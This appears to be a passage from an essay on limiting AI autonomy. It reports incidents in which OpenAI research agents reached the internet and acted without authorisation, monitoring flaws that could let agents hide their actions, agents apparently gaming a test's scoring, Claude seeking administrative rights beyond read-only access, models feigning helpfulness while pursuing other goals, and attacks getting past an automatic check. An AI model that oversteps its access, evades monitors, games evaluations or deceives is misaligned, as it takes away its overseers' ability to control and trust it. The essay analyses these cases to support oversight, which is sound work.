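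In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that the company had not intended. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI responded to the September incident by pausing all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a company statement reported by the Press Trust of India that month. This wording suggests the models could still answer questions without tools. If so, OpenAI treated their ability to act as the immediate danger, which supports Aguirre's view that an intelligent system is easier to control if it is passive.

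OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had strengthened its security and blocked internet access. These measures limited what the models could reach, but their capabilities could continue to grow.

Outside reviewers found that OpenAI's monitoring had also been unreliable. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described several weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

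These incidents show that a system can act with more autonomy than its developer intended. OpenAI meant the July agents to act only inside a test, so a rating based on their design would have understated their autonomy. Anthropic describes a smaller case in which a staff member asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automatic check blocked the attempt.

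Withholding tools from a system is therefore a more reliable way to keep its autonomy low than giving it tools and telling it not to misuse them. A model that could only return text to a person could not have carried out the July intrusion by itself. However, evidence from break-ins makes passive systems look safer than they are, because an AI system needs tools to break into a computer and so only agents will appear in the record. Passive systems can still cause harm through persuasion or bad advice, but this harm is spread over many conversations and may never be recorded as an incident.

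Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. When a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents, whereas for informational, economic and societal harms they mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the results are approximate. The results suggest that low autonomy makes a system easier to switch off, but that somebody still needs the authority to order the shutdown.

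### Harm by users and loss of control to a system

A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write 10,000 convincing emails is still in control of it, because the chatbot does what the fraudster wants and the victims are other people. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's agents did something that the company did not want and failed to prevent. Low autonomy affects these two kinds of harm very differently.

Keeping autonomy low mainly reduces the risk of people losing control to an AI system, because a model without tools can resist its operator only by persuading somebody to help. The persuasion experiments and the older worry about an oracle's dangerous plans suggest that this exception matters. Still, the system would need a person to act for it, so that person and others would have a chance to notice the problem.

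Low autonomy does much less to prevent harm by users. Aguirre points out that someone who wants to make a chemical weapon today needs the money to hire chemists and has to convince them to do something plainly illegal. A capable and loyal AI system could replace the chemists, and would be most dangerous if it obeyed its user perfectly. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but this gives the developer more control over the model and the user less. The goal of "human control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans should have control.

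Making a system passive can slow a malicious user down. A fraudster who has to copy each message by hand will reach fewer people than one whose agent sends them all. But the fraudster could avoid this delay by writing a short program that runs the model in a loop.

A user who approves without scrutiny has stopped making the decisions. This case fits neither description, because the user may have no harmful intention and the system may have no goals. Chin and colleagues discuss an argument by Kulveit and co-authors (2025) that this could happen to a whole civilisation. Economies, cultures and states could each gradually stop serving human preferences as AI took over more of their work, until people could no longer meaningfully influence the outcome.

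Low autonomy would not keep people in control if they routinely followed a passive system's advice, like Aguirre's chief executive who only clicks "yes, go ahead". In such cases, looking at how the system is deployed is more useful than classifying the model.

### Should any AI be fully autonomous?

Some researchers want to limit the autonomy of all AI. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) describe three levels of autonomy. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second also adapts to changes in its surroundings, and one at the third can develop its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. They oppose building such systems, and they reject a time limit on the restriction because they think some of their reasons will always apply.

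In support, they cite an analysis by Mitchell and co-authors (2025), who found that the risks to people increase with a system's autonomy and who also oppose fully autonomous agents. This claim about risk is simpler than Aguirre's because it doesn't depend on how general or intelligent the system is.

Adewumi and colleagues argue that lethal autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's existence even at the second level, if nobody oversees them responsibly. Aguirre's tiers, however, would not put a narrow weapon in the same class as AGI, no matter how many people it could kill. A rule that banned only full autonomy would still allow a highly intelligent general agent to pursue an objective that people had set, as long as they oversaw it.

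OpenAI's July agents show why a limit based on self-chosen objectives may be too narrow. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scoring them. They may have been pursuing their assigned task in an unacceptable way rather than choosing a new objective, in which case they were dangerous without reaching the third level.

A common reply to proposals like these is that a well-aligned agent acting alone might do less harm than one that needs approval from a tired or hurried person. Adewumi and colleagues discuss a military version of this argument by Riesen (2022), who makes a moral case for fully autonomous weapons that can "reliably adhere to the laws of war".

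A simple calculation shows when the reply would work. Suppose an agent attempts *d* dangerous actions per million and a human reviewer catches a fraction *c* of them. The number that gets through is

*d*(1 − *c*)

If *d* is 100 and the reviewer catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 86 dangerous actions per million get through. An unsupervised agent that attempted only 80 per million would be safer. But if the reviewer caught 90%, only 10 would get through, and the unsupervised agent would have to attempt a tenth as many dangerous actions as the supervised one to be equally safe. The reply is therefore much stronger against careless approval than against good review. Companies can improve review by asking people about fewer and more important actions.

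The calculation also treats dangerous actions as accidents of similar size. A misaligned agent might behave well for months and then cause serious harm when it gets the chance. Every copy of the agent could also have the same fault, while different reviewers tend to make different mistakes.

It is harder to establish that an agent is well aligned. Adewumi and colleagues cite Greenblatt and co-authors (2024), in whose work some models appeared helpful while pursuing different goals. They also object that Riesen doesn't explain how to verify that a weapon is reliable. The same objection applies to a civilian agent that a company wants to leave unsupervised.

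Anthropic's experiment doesn't answer this objection, because it tested an automatic check on an agent's actions, not an agent acting without one. It is evidence for replacing hurried approval with a better safeguard. But when Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks designed to get past it, the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

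The reply also leaves out the option of a system that can only recommend actions. An organisation can decide separately for each kind of action whether a system may act or only recommend. A hospital could let an agent reschedule routine appointments under an automatic check, because staff can reverse a mistake, but give it no means of ordering a change to a patient's medication, so that it could only recommend one.
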